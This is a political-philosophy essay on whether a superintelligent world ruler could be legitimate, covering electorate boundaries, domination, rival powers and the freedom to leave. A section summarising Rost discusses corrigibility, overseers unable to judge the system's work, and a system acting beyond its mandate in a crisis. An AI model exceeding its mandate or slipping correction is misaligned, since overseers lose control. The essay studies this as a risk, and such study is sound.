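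If the principle were based on a claim to regulate people's conduct, as Beckman bases it, it would no longer depend on force. It would then cover a ruler that publishes rules and relies on people to follow them. Greenberg's *How to Explain Things with Force* explains that law can work this way by changing people's moral reasons, even if they don't feel obliged to obey the law as such. For instance, a law can make it unfair to fish while everyone else holds back.

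However, the winches are a problem for the authority view. The voters could tell the ruler to make sure that nobody fishes on the high seas, and say nothing to the skippers. Their decision would then claim to regulate only the machine's conduct. So if a ruler stopped giving people orders and managed their surroundings instead, it would no longer have human subjects in Beckman's sense, though it might control people more completely than before.

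Domination, or subjection to someone's unchecked power, is present under all four methods, because whoever controls the ruler can switch between them at will. Abizadeh notes that freedom from domination closely resembles Raz's independence condition. But courts and fixed limits can also check power, so it isn't clear that the remedy has to be a vote. Suppose a hundred million people made the ruler's laws, a constitution strictly limited those laws, and an independent court heard appeals from everyone else. The billions of other people might not be dominated, but they would still have no part in making the laws they lived under. Followers of the philosopher Philip Pettit could reply that power remains unchecked unless the people under it can democratically force it to serve their common interests. On that view people need a vote, but someone who thinks a good court is enough will want a further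 argument for this.

The remaining option is to widen coercion to include design and manipulation, or to count them alongside it. Raz already names manipulation in his independence condition. Abizadeh restricted his 2008 argument to coercion "on methodological grounds" but said he didn't discount the need to justify other forms of power, such as ideological manipulation. He also holds that a change in people's wishes can make their options adequate, because they may come to value what they already have, but can't make them independent. On this view, the skipper who has lost the wish to fish may have plenty of good options and still be subject to someone else's will. Rich reaches a similar conclusion in an op-ed summarised in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*. He thinks people have no right to commit crimes, but that preventing most crimes by influencing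 people's thoughts would threaten their freedom of thought.

Widening the principle fits its purpose better than the other options do, but it may include far too much. It could cover speed bumps and childproof lids, which remove options by design, and election campaigns, which try to change what people want. The principle could be limited to influence that bypasses people's judgment, but a superintelligence might not need to bypass it. It could give each skipper true and relevant arguments, in the order most likely to move her, and convince nearly all of them. Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, compares a community that technology keeps safe with an equally safe one whose citizens do "the right thing for the right reason". The skippers might seem to belong to the second community, but someone else decided in advance what they would believe.

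A better test might be whether a ruler settles what everyone will do by using design or persuasion in place of a law. An election campaign would not meet this test, because its opponents can answer it and voters can ignore it. The ruler's campaign against fishing would meet it, even if every argument in it were sound. The skippers would then have a claim to a say in the ban even though they now fully agree with it. Their agreement can hardly show that they didn't need to be asked, because the ruler deliberately brought it about.

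## What changes when nobody is outside

Abizadeh's argument began with foreigners. A superintelligent ruler who governs everyone has none, and this makes the boundary problem easier. But there are also no rival powers to shelter dissidents or press for change, which makes the ruler more dangerous no matter who votes. Some theorists also think that a people exists only in contrast to outsiders, so without outsiders there would be no people to vote.

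### A boundary with nobody beyond it

The externality problem Abizadeh describes disappears when a boundary leaves nobody out, because there are no outsiders to wrong. The border controls he lists, including police dogs, electric wires and helicopters, would have no one to keep out.

By definition, the ruler's enforcement reaches everyone, but the electoral roll could still omit a billion people. They would be outside the electorate while remaining subject to the ruler.

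When some people are outside the electorate, voters can also shift harm onto them. In a 2004 draft of a paper on the boundary problem, Arrhenius imagines the US government holding a referendum on where to resume atmospheric nuclear tests. Fallout from one site would harm only Americans, in Nevada, while fallout from the other, near the border, would harm only Mexicans. The Americans vote overwhelmingly for the site near the border. If the demos consists only of a state's own people, there is nothing wrong with this decision.

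Under a ruler with a worldwide electorate, the Mexicans would vote too, but they might still lose, because there are about 340 million Americans and 130 million Mexicans, and most other people might not care which site the government used. Miller, in his chapter of Bowman's collection, warns against assuming that a vote will help the people who receive it. The existing majority may carry on as before, or harden its position when new voters challenge it. Including the Mexicans is an improvement, because the majority now has to count their votes, but they become a minority and the vote doesn't protect them from the fallout.

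### Does including everyone end the regress?

Including everyone might also end Whelan's regress of votes about who may vote. In a footnote to the same draft, Arrhenius wrote that the regress "has an obvious end: when everybody is included". His 2018 article was more careful, because a small electorate can keep choosing itself as the electorate and never reach that end.

Let *D*₀ be the people who vote on a law, *D*₁ the people who chose *D*₀, *D*₂ the people who chose *D*₁, and so on. If a small group names itself every time, then *D*₀, *D*₁ and *D*₂ are all the same group. The sequence is stable, but anyone outside the group can still ask why nobody consulted her. Only stopping at a group that contains everyone leaves no one with this complaint, and nothing in the procedure forces people to get there.

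Agné (2010) relies on a similar thought in *Why democracy must be global*. He disputes the view that founding a political order is always somewhat illegitimate. He objects to delimiting a people through a process that "begins with the exclusion of some people", and a founding that involved the whole world would not begin that way.

It could end that way, though. Suppose all the world's adults vote on who may take part in future decisions, and a majority restricts the vote to people who have finished secondary school. Everyone had a say in *D*₁, but *D*₀ leaves out hundreds of millions of people, who must live under the ruler's laws for the rest of their lives. They were asked, but they can still complain that the others had no right to take away their vote, and the regress has no bearing on that complaint. Abizadeh's theory can support them, because it requires equal terms as well as participation.

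Miller observes that philosophers who think the demos is unbounded in principle immediately concede that a worldwide electorate is impossible in practice. A superintelligent ruler might remove this obstacle by collecting the votes itself, but its builders would still have to decide who counts as "everyone", such as whether to include children.

Nili (2017), in *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform*, considers the boundary problem a distraction from thinking about global reform. Nili argues that exclusion isn't wrong in itself, and that when it is clearly wrong, as when a racist government denies a minority the vote, it can be condemned on ordinary moral grounds without a theory of the demos.

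Nili also draws an awkward consequence from Abizadeh's premises. Democratic laws have a special claim to obedience because they come from a procedure that treats people as equals. If a state wrongs billions of foreigners by denying them a say in its border laws, its legal system as a whole no longer treats people as equals, so even its laws on other matters lose that special claim on its own citizens. This is hard to believe about a country with ordinary immigration controls, but much easier to believe about a ruler that leaves a billion of its own subjects off the electoral roll. Nili similarly accepts that a state with official racial segregation can't ask for obedience in the name of equality.

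So Nili's objection does little to weaken the case for a worldwide electorate under a worldwide ruler. It is a stronger objection to creating a world power on the grounds that only a worldwide demos would end the regress. The regress is a puzzle in democratic theory, and it would be reckless to put the whole Earth under one enforcer to solve it.

### Rival powers

Liberals have long tried to prevent tyranny by dividing power, and many of them value separate states for the same reason. Abizadeh gives two reasons why a person should fear a local tyranny less than a global one: other states might help bring about change inside it, and they might offer her refuge in the meantime. He adds that outside pressure can work whether borders are open or closed, but refuge requires other states to let people in.

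South Africa's opponents of apartheid could leave the country and get support from abroad. The African National Congress had its headquarters in exile in Zambia, and foreign boycotts and sanctions put pressure on the government. In Bowman's collection, Ashwini Vasanthakumar argues that exiles often keep a stake in how their home country fares and can therefore legitimately influence its politics. But exiles need somewhere outside the country to do this from, and a dissident under the superintelligent ruler could only move from one part of its territory to another.

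In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred separate states, even in a condition of war, to a single power that had absorbed the others. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a "soulless despotism" would crush what is good in people and then collapse into anarchy. John Rawls agreed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire whose regions and peoples constantly fought for their freedom.

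Kant and Rawls both had human governments in mind, which rely on officials and soldiers who may be far away, badly informed or disloyal. A superintelligent ruler could enforce a law as firmly in Lima as in Oslo. That would remove Kant's reason for expecting anarchy, and it might stop the rebels Rawls expected before they could organise. The danger of despotism would remain and, if anything, grow, because the collapse Kant feared would also have brought the despotism to an end.

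In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world state could last much longer than the totalitarian states of the twentieth century. Those states had freer and richer neighbours, and the comparison made their people, including some of their leaders, lose faith in the system. With no such neighbours, a world state could stagnate for centuries without anyone seeing how much better life might be. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a state would arise within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

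Caplan also thought that totalitarian states tend to soften when a leader dies and a milder one takes over. A superintelligent ruler does not have to die, but it takes its rules from human voters, and later generations may want different rules. This gives it a source of change that a dictatorship lacks, provided the voters can learn about alternatives and the ruler does what they decide.

A serious argument for a single ruler is that rival powers, though they shelter dissidents, also invade each other. The wars of the twentieth century killed tens of millions, and Kant thought independent states needed a federation to keep the peace. A ruler that ended war would save many more people than refuge abroad has saved in most decades. But that benefit depends on the ruler staying good, and rival powers are useful mainly when a ruler turns bad.

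These warnings are easy to mistake for arguments about who should vote, but most of them are about whether the ruler should exist.

| Concern | Would a worldwide electorate help? | Is it a reason not to have the ruler? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters send harm to people who have no vote | Yes, though a minority can still lose | Not by itself |
| Regions fight to break away | Perhaps, if people accept the results of votes | Yes, unless the ruler can keep the peace justly |
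| Nobody can offer refuge or apply outside pressure | No | Yes |
| Nobody can see how others live under a different system | Only if voters allow real differences within the ruler's territory | Yes |

Losing the protection of foreign governments still bears indirectly on voting, because people then have to rely more on whatever protection remains at home. If a vote gives people some protection against domination, as Miller argues, it would matter more under the ruler than under a state with neighbours, though it couldn't replace the protection that neighbours provide.

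### Does a people need an other?

Some theorists would object that a worldwide demos is not a demos. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, argued in *The Concept of the Political* that politics depends on the distinction between friends and enemies. He reasoned that a political community must be able to have an enemy, so there must be at least two communities. Humanity as a whole has no enemy, at least not on this planet. Schmitt thought that if humanity became so united that conflict was impossible, there would be culture, law and entertainment, but no politics or state.

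The political theorist Chantal Mouffe adapts this idea to democracy. Abizadeh quotes her view that democratic equality requires people to distinguish who belongs to the demos from who is "exterior to it", and so "cannot exist without the necessary correlate of inequality". On this view, citizens are equal as citizens partly because other people are not citizens, and membership would lose its meaning if it included everyone.

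This doesn't seem right about the vote. Norwegian men's votes didn't become meaningless in 1913, when Norwegian women gained the same right in national elections. Mouffe could reply that Norway still had foreigners. But what made the vote valuable to a woman in Bergen was her influence over Norwegian law, and she would have had that influence whether or not Swedes could vote in Norway too. (Each vote would have counted for less, but that is a problem of numbers rather than of meaning.)

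*Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?* (Abizadeh 2005) examines two arguments that seem to support Schmitt and Mouffe. One, from Hegel, is that I can see myself as a self only if someone I recognise as a self also recognises me. The other, from Charles Taylor, is that people develop a sense of self through dialogue. Abizadeh thinks that applying either argument to groups commits a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. Even if each person needs other people, it doesn't follow that a group needs another group. A member of a worldwide demos would have about eight billion others to recognise and talk to.

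Abizadeh then answers each theorist separately. He accuses Schmitt of confusing internal sovereignty, a power's supreme authority over its own territory, with external sovereignty, its independence from other powers. The two look inseparable because states usually have both. But a superintelligent ruler could have internal sovereignty without external sovereignty, since there would be no other powers for it to be independent of. The eight billion people it ruled would still disagree about taxes and punishments, as citizens do now, though Schmitt might refuse to call this politics.

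Abizadeh argues that Mouffe confuses difference with alterity. An identity may require a contrast, but not necessarily with another group of people. A worldwide people could contrast itself with its own past, as a country may define itself against its former dictatorship. Or it could contrast itself with the machine that rules it. Being human, unlike their ruler, might be one of the few things that people from Lagos and Osaka have in common.

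If Mouffe were right about human psychology, though, a people with no outsiders might look for some among its own members. A majority could decide that only those who speak a certain language or follow a certain religion truly belong to the people. Abizadeh warned of this drift toward ethnic nationalism in *On the Demos and Its Kin*. If the demos consists of everyone subject to the power, as he proposes, the majority has no grounds for excluding the minority, who are subject to it too.

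Abizadeh (2005) concludes only that a shared global identity isn't a contradiction, though it may face many obstacles. Whether people could feel enough solidarity to govern themselves together is a separate, empirical question. Miller thinks democracies need solidarity so that people will willingly obey laws they voted against and majorities will look for decisions that minorities can accept.

A superintelligent ruler would weaken the first reason, because it could enforce laws without anyone's willing cooperation. But this makes the second reason more important. Under a human government, a majority has a motive to compromise because millions of people might ignore a law they hate, and a perfect enforcer would remove that motive.

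Even if Schmitt's definition of politics is wrong, one of his questions is still relevant. He asked who would hold the frightening power that would arise if economic and technical organisation united the whole Earth. He didn't accept that things would simply run themselves. The same question arises about a machine that follows human instructions.

### A smaller domain or a narrower scope

So far, the remedy for leaving people out has been to add them to the electorate, but Miller points out that there are others. Ideally, a deciding body's constituency, domain and scope fit each other, so that a group of people decides matters that are properly theirs, for the area where they, and only they, live. When the three don't fit, one can add or remove voters, change the area that the decisions cover, or change the matters that the body decides. Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection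 but not about health services, and Miller doesn't think this makes it undemocratic.

He applies the same reasoning to American laws that make terrorism or drug trafficking a crime anywhere in the world. He thinks states should mostly stop making such laws and rely on agreements with each other, rather than give foreigners a vote on them. Similarly, the right response to a machine that enforces rules everywhere may be to make it enforce fewer rules, or enforce them in fewer places. If it governed only Europe, for example, some people would again live outside its rule.

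How far to go depends on what one wants from democracy. Miller stresses political equality and solidarity. Equality requires more than equal votes, because a group that loses every vote has no real influence. He therefore favours political units whose members have overlapping interests, so that people who lose one vote can expect to win others. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Christiano's idea of a "common world", in which nearly everyone's fundamental interests are connected with those of nearly everyone else.

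The whole Earth is such a world for some matters but clearly not for others. An engineered virus released in one city could kill people on every continent, and no country can protect itself by controlling only its own laboratories. But how a village in Peru shares its irrigation water hardly affects the fundamental interests of people in Norway. Miller's approach would support keeping questions like virus control with a worldwide electorate and taking questions like village irrigation away from it.

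Robert Goodin, in the same collection, is less willing to group voters by place. He argues that territorial electorates once made sense because people who live near each other interact more often, more deeply and in more ways. Now that people also affect each other at a distance, the same reasoning supports extending votes beyond state borders. This suggests that a smaller domain would sometimes leave out people the ruler affects. If the ruler governed only Europe but its factories polluted Morocco's air, Moroccans would have the outsider's complaint.

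Miller's remedy suits a superintelligent ruler better than a worldwide vote does in one respect, because it addresses the dangers that Kant, Rawls and Caplan described, which a larger electorate mostly doesn't. A smaller domain restores rivals, places of refuge and other governments for comparison. A narrower scope still leaves the ruler without rivals, but limits the matters over which it can be tyrannical. Miller also doubts that every legitimate rule needs direct democratic control, since states can make valuable international rules by negotiating. Governments might therefore agree by treaty on what the machine may do, but this would do little for people whose governments ignore them.

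The weak point is keeping the scope narrow. Parliament and the courts would stop Oxford's councillors from taking over the health service, but it isn't obvious what would stop a machine far more capable than any parliament.

### A bounded role for a superintelligence

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines an arrangement much like the one Miller's approach suggests. A superintelligence would form a tier of government above the existing ones. A constitution would limit it to a specified area, such as checking whether countries comply with treaties, and lower tiers would keep full authority over everything else. Human institutions could override, suspend or dissolve it, and would periodically have to reauthorise it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so that any failures come from the arrangement and not from a hostile machine.

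Rost draws six requirements from political theory and AI safety research, checks that they work on existing institutions, and then applies them to this imagined case. A proposal that fails any one requirement is inadequate.

| Requirement | Existing comparison | Problem with a superintelligence | Kind of problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy: people can assess the reasons for decisions | A secret algorithm in US criminal sentencing | Humans may be unable to follow its reasoning even with full access | Needs new theory |
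| Accountability: overseers can question and punish it | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its work | May yield to technical progress |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | It must accept limits that it could overcome | May yield to technical progress |
| Non-domination: people can contest its power | The European Commission | Its abilities give it unchecked power, whatever its mandate | Needs new theory |
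| Subsidiarity: it handles only what lower levels can't | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | It does almost everything better, so its mandate keeps growing | May yield to better design |
| Resilience: its failure doesn't bring down everything else | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everyone depends on one system | May yield to better design |

Rost counts four of these (legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience) as structural failures, meaning they would remain however engineers built the system. These failures also make each other worse. A central bank can be secretive and still answer to a legislature that understands inflation and can replace its governor. But if nobody can evaluate a superintelligence's work, explaining its decisions, questioning it and punishing it all become ineffective.

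One objection is that requirements taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn a ruler that people can't understand. Rost replies that the same requirements give mixed results for human institutions, so the test isn't rigged. This only partly answers the objection, because a test can distinguish well between central banks and still be impossible for anything much cleverer than its overseers to pass.

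The legitimacy problem is also less severe for a ruler that takes its rules from voters. A fisher in Chile can understand a ban on high-seas fishing and the arguments for it, even if she can't follow how the machine tracks every boat. The problem returns if voters rely on the machine to tell them which rules they need.

The failure of subsidiarity is the most damaging for Miller's remedy, and it doesn't depend on any theory of public reasons. Rost describes three ways in which a narrow mandate could grow:

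- Legislatures see how well the system performs and hand it more tasks, each time through a proper democratic decision.
- In a crisis it acts beyond its mandate, and people approve afterwards because it worked.
- The limits of its mandate are vague. A system that prevents engineered pandemics might need to control laboratory supplies, then shipping, then much of world trade.

Rost suggests a different defence for each: a constitution that is hard to change, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle where the mandate ends. The European Union shows how weak such defences can be even without a gap in ability. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed EU law on collective action, such as strikes, went beyond what the Union should decide. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but it cited a lack of political support among governments and didn't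 accept the parliaments' view. The rules would have let the Commission go ahead despite the objections.

Several superintelligences with different goals might check each other, which Rost thinks could improve resilience and reduce domination. This would bring back something like rival powers within a single system of government. Their ability to protect anyone would depend on their staying rivals, since machines that cooperated perfectly would be hard to distinguish from one ruler.

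So a narrow scope is useful, but it can't replace a worldwide electorate. As long as the machine's rules apply everywhere, the decision to give it another task affects people everywhere. Reauthorisation raises the same problem. Rost requires human institutions to renew the arrangement periodically but doesn't specify what happens if most countries vote to renew it and one refuses. Letting that country withdraw would mean that some people live outside the ruler's power again, while making it stay would keep its people under a power they had just voted to end.

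## What the possibility of leaving does for legitimacy

A country that voted against renewing a worldwide ruler might ask to leave its rule. People in ordinary states can sometimes escape a law they hate by moving abroad, and philosophers have given several reasons why this freedom helps make a state's power legitimate. Some treat staying as a sign of consent. Others value the freedom to leave because it protects people from bad government, or because power seems less objectionable when people can escape it.

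### What counts as exit

Exit from a ruler means moving to where its enforcement does not reach. To do this, a person needs a legal right to leave, a place to go, and the ability to bear what she would lose by leaving. She may have one of these without the others.

| Person | Legal right to leave | Place to go | Bearable cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A young Swede who wants to live in Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
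| A young East German in 1970 | No | Yes, West Germany | No, because guards might shoot her |
| A farmworker with no savings who speaks only her own language | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Someone whom every other country refuses to admit | Yes | No | Does not arise |
| Anyone under a superintelligent ruler | Makes no difference | No | Does not arise |

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to leave any country, but Miller denies that people have a general right to enter another one. In *The Law of Peoples*, John Rawls required even a decent undemocratic society to let its members emigrate. He considered the objection that this right is pointless if nobody has to let them in, and answered that the right to marry also depends on someone else's agreement. This is a fair answer when many countries might agree. Under a superintelligent ruler that governs everywhere, nobody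 could use the right to emigrate because there would be no other country to admit them.

Neither refusing to vote nor disobeying is exit. A woman who boycotts every referendum still has to live with the results, and a skipper who defies a fishing ban remains within reach of the patrol ships. Someone who hides in a forest has left the ruler's power only if the ruler can't enforce its rules there.

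### Staying as a sign of consent

Locke (1689) held in *Second Treatise of Government* that only a person's own consent can subject them to any earthly power. But very few people promise to obey their government, so Locke argued that most people consent tacitly. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or even travels freely on its roads thereby agrees to obey its laws for as long as they do so. A landowner who has given only tacit consent can end this obligation by giving up the land, and may then join another commonwealth or found a new one with others in any place "they can find free and unpossessed".

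Locke's argument from tacit consent depends on exit, because using a road shows agreement only if the traveller could have gone somewhere else. Locke also cited exit in reply to defenders of monarchy who held that people are born subject to a ruler and can never start a new government. He replied with historical evidence that people had always left the governments they were born under and founded others. Otherwise, he argued, there would have been "only one universal monarchy". A superintelligent ruler would create a universal government, but on Locke's theory it would have no authority over anyone who had not consented.

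Even where people can leave, tacit consent justifies less than this argument might suggest. Locke thought that a foreigner could live under a government all her life, and be bound in conscience to obey it, without becoming a member, because membership required an express promise. So tacit consent might explain why a resident must obey the law, but it doesn't show that she has had, or should have, any part in making it. In Locke's view, someone who gives express consent is bound permanently unless the government collapses or formally releases him, so the people who have most clearly consented lose the right to leave.

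The ruler could instead ask every adult to expressly promise to obey. Some would promise sincerely, and their promises might bind them. But a person who refused under Locke's governments could go elsewhere, whereas under the ruler she would live under the same laws as everyone who agreed. The ruler couldn't cite their promises as the source of its authority over her.

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), doubted that staying shows consent even where leaving is legal. He asked whether a poor artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has a free choice to leave. He compared the artisan to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he left, and who therefore doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying on board. Hume added that people can consent only if they think they have a choice, and most don't think so because they believe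 they owe allegiance to their government from birth.

Hume also mentioned rulers who forbade their subjects to leave. The emperor Tiberius treated a Roman knight's attempt to flee to the Parthians as a crime, and the old Muscovites banned travel on pain of death. In Hume's view, a prince could reasonably stop his subjects from emigrating if so many wanted to leave that his kingdom would empty. They would lose their freedom of choice but still owe him allegiance. Allegiance must therefore rest on something other than choice, and Hume thought it rested on people's need for government.

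A defender of the superintelligent ruler could argue that if the authority of governments never rested on the freedom to leave, a ruler without exits has lost nothing that its authority requires. This seems right about consent, but it doesn't show that closing the exits does no harm. The sleeper on Hume's ship may not have agreed to the captain's rule, but he is still much better off if the ship stops at a port where he can get off.

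Even if every adult alive truly consented to setting up the ruler, knowing that they could never leave, the more than one hundred million children born in its first year would not have consented. Hume observed that each generation could choose its own government by general consent if generations replaced one another all at once, as those of silkworms and butterflies do, but people are born and die every hour. Locke, who relied on consent far more than Hume did, insisted that parents' agreements cannot bind their children.

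Tacit consent is most plausible for newcomers. Hume thought its truest example was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. In Bowman's collection, Goodin and Arrhenius quote Miller's similar view that visitors consent to a country's existing laws when they arrive.

Goodin and Arrhenius compare this with a doctrine in tort law. If someone builds a factory beside your house and its fumes damage your property, he owes you compensation. But if you build your house beside his factory, knowing about the fumes, you have "come to the nuisance" and can't claim compensation. Similarly, an Australian who runs betting websites and moves to Sweden, knowing that Swedish law forbids residents to run them, could have avoided the law by staying at home. Her case is less clear if she is about to move when Sweden calls a referendum on introducing the ban.

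Courts have not always accepted this doctrine. In the English case *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), a doctor built a consulting room next to a confectioner who had used noisy mortars for more than twenty years. The doctor sued over the noise and won. So a person who knowingly moves towards a harm doesn't always lose the right to object to it. The comparison still seems reasonable for tourists.

Nobody would come to live under the superintelligent ruler in this way. The first generation it ruled would be like the householder who was there before the factory, and people who lost the founding vote could say that the ruler had come to them.

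### Leaving as protection

Exit can protect people whether or not it signals consent. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers, members and citizens can leave or use what he called voice, which means complaining and trying to change things. The two can support each other. A company listens more carefully to a complaint if the customer could easily go elsewhere, and a government may do the same if it fears losing its taxpayers.

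The political theorist Mark Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that democratic theorists have wrongly left exit to economists. Exit can give power to people who have little voice. An employee who can easily find a similar job doesn't need to persuade her boss or win over her colleagues to escape bad treatment. A vote works only if enough other people vote the same way. This difference would matter a great deal to a small religious community under a worldwide electorate, because its members could leave without winning a vote if there were somewhere else to live.

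However, Hirschman also thought that exit can weaken voice. When Nigerian businesses could send goods by lorry, the customers most likely to complain about the railways stopped using them. The railways could rely on public money, so they had little reason to improve. Parents who care most about education may also be the first to take their children out of a bad state school. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, presumably because critics abroad troubled them less than critics at home.

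Closing every exit might have an advantage. If rich and well-connected people couldn't escape the ruler's laws, they would have a stronger motive to improve them. But they might instead use their influence to get exemptions for themselves.

Both effects occurred in East Germany. Roughly three million people left before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and Hirschman later argued that their departure had weakened opposition at home for decades. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. Their departure helped bring protesters onto the streets, and the government fell. Hirschman concluded that exit had strengthened voice this time.

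The threat to leave puts pressure on a government only if the government needs the people who might go. East Germany couldn't easily replace the doctors and engineers it was losing. A superintelligent ruler might be able to do such people's work itself, and in that case neither the machine nor the voters who instruct it would lose much if they left. Exit would still protect those who left, by giving them somewhere better to live, but it would do little for those who stayed. Opening an exit wouldn't solve this part of the problem, because it comes from the machine's abilities and not from its worldwide reach.

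### Power that people can't escape

The possibility of exit also affects domination. In the relationships Honohan has in mind, the dominated people "either cannot leave the relationship, or exit costs are too high". A cook with savings and three other job offers depends much less on her employer's goodwill than one whose employer has locked away her passport.

Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary defender of freedom as non-domination, denies that every existing state dominates people just because hardly anyone can live outside all states. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he calls the power to force people into a state's territory, or to keep them there against their will, "corralling power". A state that fences its citizens in has this power, and Pettit thinks the citizens can remove it through a constitutional right to leave. But he calls the need to live under some state a "historical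 necessity", which doesn't result from any one state's power. Today, he says, only an invading state could force people into its jurisdiction.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny mocked an earlier version of this claim, and Pettit concedes that Kolodny was right to do so. Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* gives a fuller reason for the claim. It argues that a state's choice to remain in existence isn't voluntary, because the state has no acceptable alternative, and so it doesn't impose its will on its members merely by continuing to exist.

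The founding of a superintelligent ruler would be hard to defend in this way. Somebody would have to decide to extend its enforcement to the whole Earth, and for people who opposed that decision, the founding would resemble an invasion. The defence might become more plausible later. After a century, people might depend on the machine for food and medicine, so that shutting it down would kill millions. Its continued existence would then have no acceptable alternative, and by Pettit's test it wouldn't dominate people simply by continuing to exist. That conclusion seems too generous to whoever created the dependence. And even if the machine had to keep running, it wouldn't necessarily have to rule everywhere. It could keep supplying hospitals around the world while leaving one large island to govern itself.

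The reason nobody can leave also matters. If people can't settle on Mars because nobody knows how to survive there, the ruler isn't responsible for the lack of an exit. If they could settle there but the ruler grounds their rockets, it is exercising corralling power by fencing them in.

Pettit doesn't think the freedom to leave is enough to prevent domination. A state with open borders may still single out people it dislikes, or impose whatever laws it wants on everyone. He would prevent the first with the rule of law and independent courts, and the second with elections and ways for people to contest decisions. Kolodny objects that a people strong enough to control the state could itself dominate each citizen. Pettit replies that the people act as a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting at elections, whereas a town council can make a new plan for almost any purpose. Similarly,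 drivers who follow the rules of the road avoid collisions together, but this gives them no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

The reply works much less well for voters who can give a machine any instruction. They could propose confiscating one unpopular family's house, vote on it and have the machine carry it out the same day. This makes them more like the council than like the drivers. In an ordinary state, the family might at least be able to move abroad. Under the ruler, they would depend entirely on legal limits to what the voters could order and on the machine's compliance with those limits.

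Kolodny's own theory, in his book *The Pecking Order* (2023), gives exit a different role. He thinks the basic complaint is about inferiority, meaning that one person stands beneath another in a social hierarchy. Unequal power is less objectionable when certain factors temper it. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists some of them, including whether the inequality is brief, limited in content or escapable. For example, a yoga teacher has power over students for an hour, only about their posture, and anyone can walk out.

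None of these excuses applies to states. In passages that Pettit quotes, Kolodny calls the state's power "vastly superior, final and inescapable" and says that people can hardly avoid living under some state. He therefore looks for other conditions that could keep officials from being the citizens' superiors. Officials should use their power only for impersonal reasons, with no more discretion than those reasons require. They should be subject to their own decisions and answer to the citizens, who should have equal opportunities to influence how officials use their power.

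Kolodny's condition of equal influence applies to people under *untempered* power. The freedom to leave can temper power, and so weaken a person's claim to an equal say. People in the yoga class have little claim to vote on the exercises, partly because they can easily go home. People under the superintelligent ruler cannot leave. This strengthens the case for giving them equal votes but doesn't prove it, because Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary when a state meets his other conditions.

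In *Authors Meet The Critics* (2025), an exchange about the book, Kolodny maintains that only natural individuals can be one another's superiors or inferiors. On his theory, nobody would be the inferior of a machine that wrote all the laws itself, with no humans behind it, even if they could never escape it. Pettit would still object, because he thinks people can be dominated by wills other than those of individual humans. Kolodny could perhaps raise some other complaint about the machine, but not inferiority, which he considers more serious.

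Kolodny's and Pettit's theories agree more closely about a machine that takes its rules from voters. Kolodny says that without its robes and badges, the state is "other people", and the people behind this machine would be its voters. Both Kolodny and Pettit could therefore object to the position of a woman without a vote.

### Is exit already missing?

Perhaps a ruler whose subjects can't leave would be nothing new. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls developed his theory for a closed society, which people enter only by birth and leave only by death. He acknowledged that this was a considerable simplification, but he thought that real emigration makes less difference than one might expect. Leaving a country means leaving the language, culture and people that have shaped one's life. A right to emigrate therefore can't make accepting a government voluntary in the way that a right to leave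 a church makes membership voluntary.

The facts mostly support Rawls. The United Nations estimates that about 300 million people, fewer than 4 per cent of the world's population, live outside the country where they were born. Locke's empty places have almost disappeared too, because states claim nearly all the habitable land on Earth. The exceptions are unattractive, such as Bir Tawil, a patch of desert between Egypt and Sudan. If existing states can be legitimate even though people can't escape government, it may seem inconsistent to condemn a superintelligent ruler because people can't escape it.

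This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks that exit makes government consensual. If a Norwegian doesn't consent to Norwegian law by staying in Norway, she wouldn't have much consent to lose when a worldwide ruler took over. But the objection is much weaker against people who value exit for protection, because people who can't escape all government may still be able to change governments. Most adults have to earn a living, but they are safer with a thousand possible employers than with one. A gay man who moves from a country that would imprison him to one that wouldn't is still under a government, but he has escaped the law he objected to.

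People who can't leave may still benefit when others can. Hume's poor artisan can't afford to emigrate, but the king may tax him less harshly for fear that richer craftsmen will go. Under a superintelligent ruler that no one can leave, the artisan would lose this protection too.

For some people, though, the change would be small. Many refugees spend years in camps because no country will let them settle, and a worldwide ruler that abolished borders might give them more freedom of movement. The loss would be greatest for people who can now move to a better-governed country, and for those whose governments treat them better because others can move.

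A superintelligent ruler also changes who is responsible for the lack of an exit. Roughly two hundred governments now divide up the world's land, and none of them decided that every place should belong to a state. No single government could easily create a place outside all states, either. If Norway gave up the Arctic islands of Svalbard, another country would probably claim them. Under a superintelligent ruler, the people who keep everyone in could also let them out by instructing the machine to leave some region alone. Anyone who wanted to leave would know whom to ask, and if those people refused, they would be deciding to keep her in.

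This difference matters for Pettit's account, since it separates corralling power from historical necessity, but it matters less to the person who is stuck. A woman turned away by every foreign consulate has no more options than one whom a single authority refuses to let go. Existing states also bear some blame, because they could set land aside together, as twelve of them did in 1959 when they signed a treaty reserving Antarctica for peaceful purposes. Pettit says that people can complain of injustice to whoever can put it right, even if nobody is to blame for causing it. Existing states therefore already have some responsibility for the missing exit, though a single ruler's responsibility would be much clearer.

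The ruler's voters might refuse to allow an exit for fear that someone on an unpoliced island would engineer a virus. This is a reason to stop the islanders from making viruses, but it wouldn't justify taxing them or choosing what their children learn at school.

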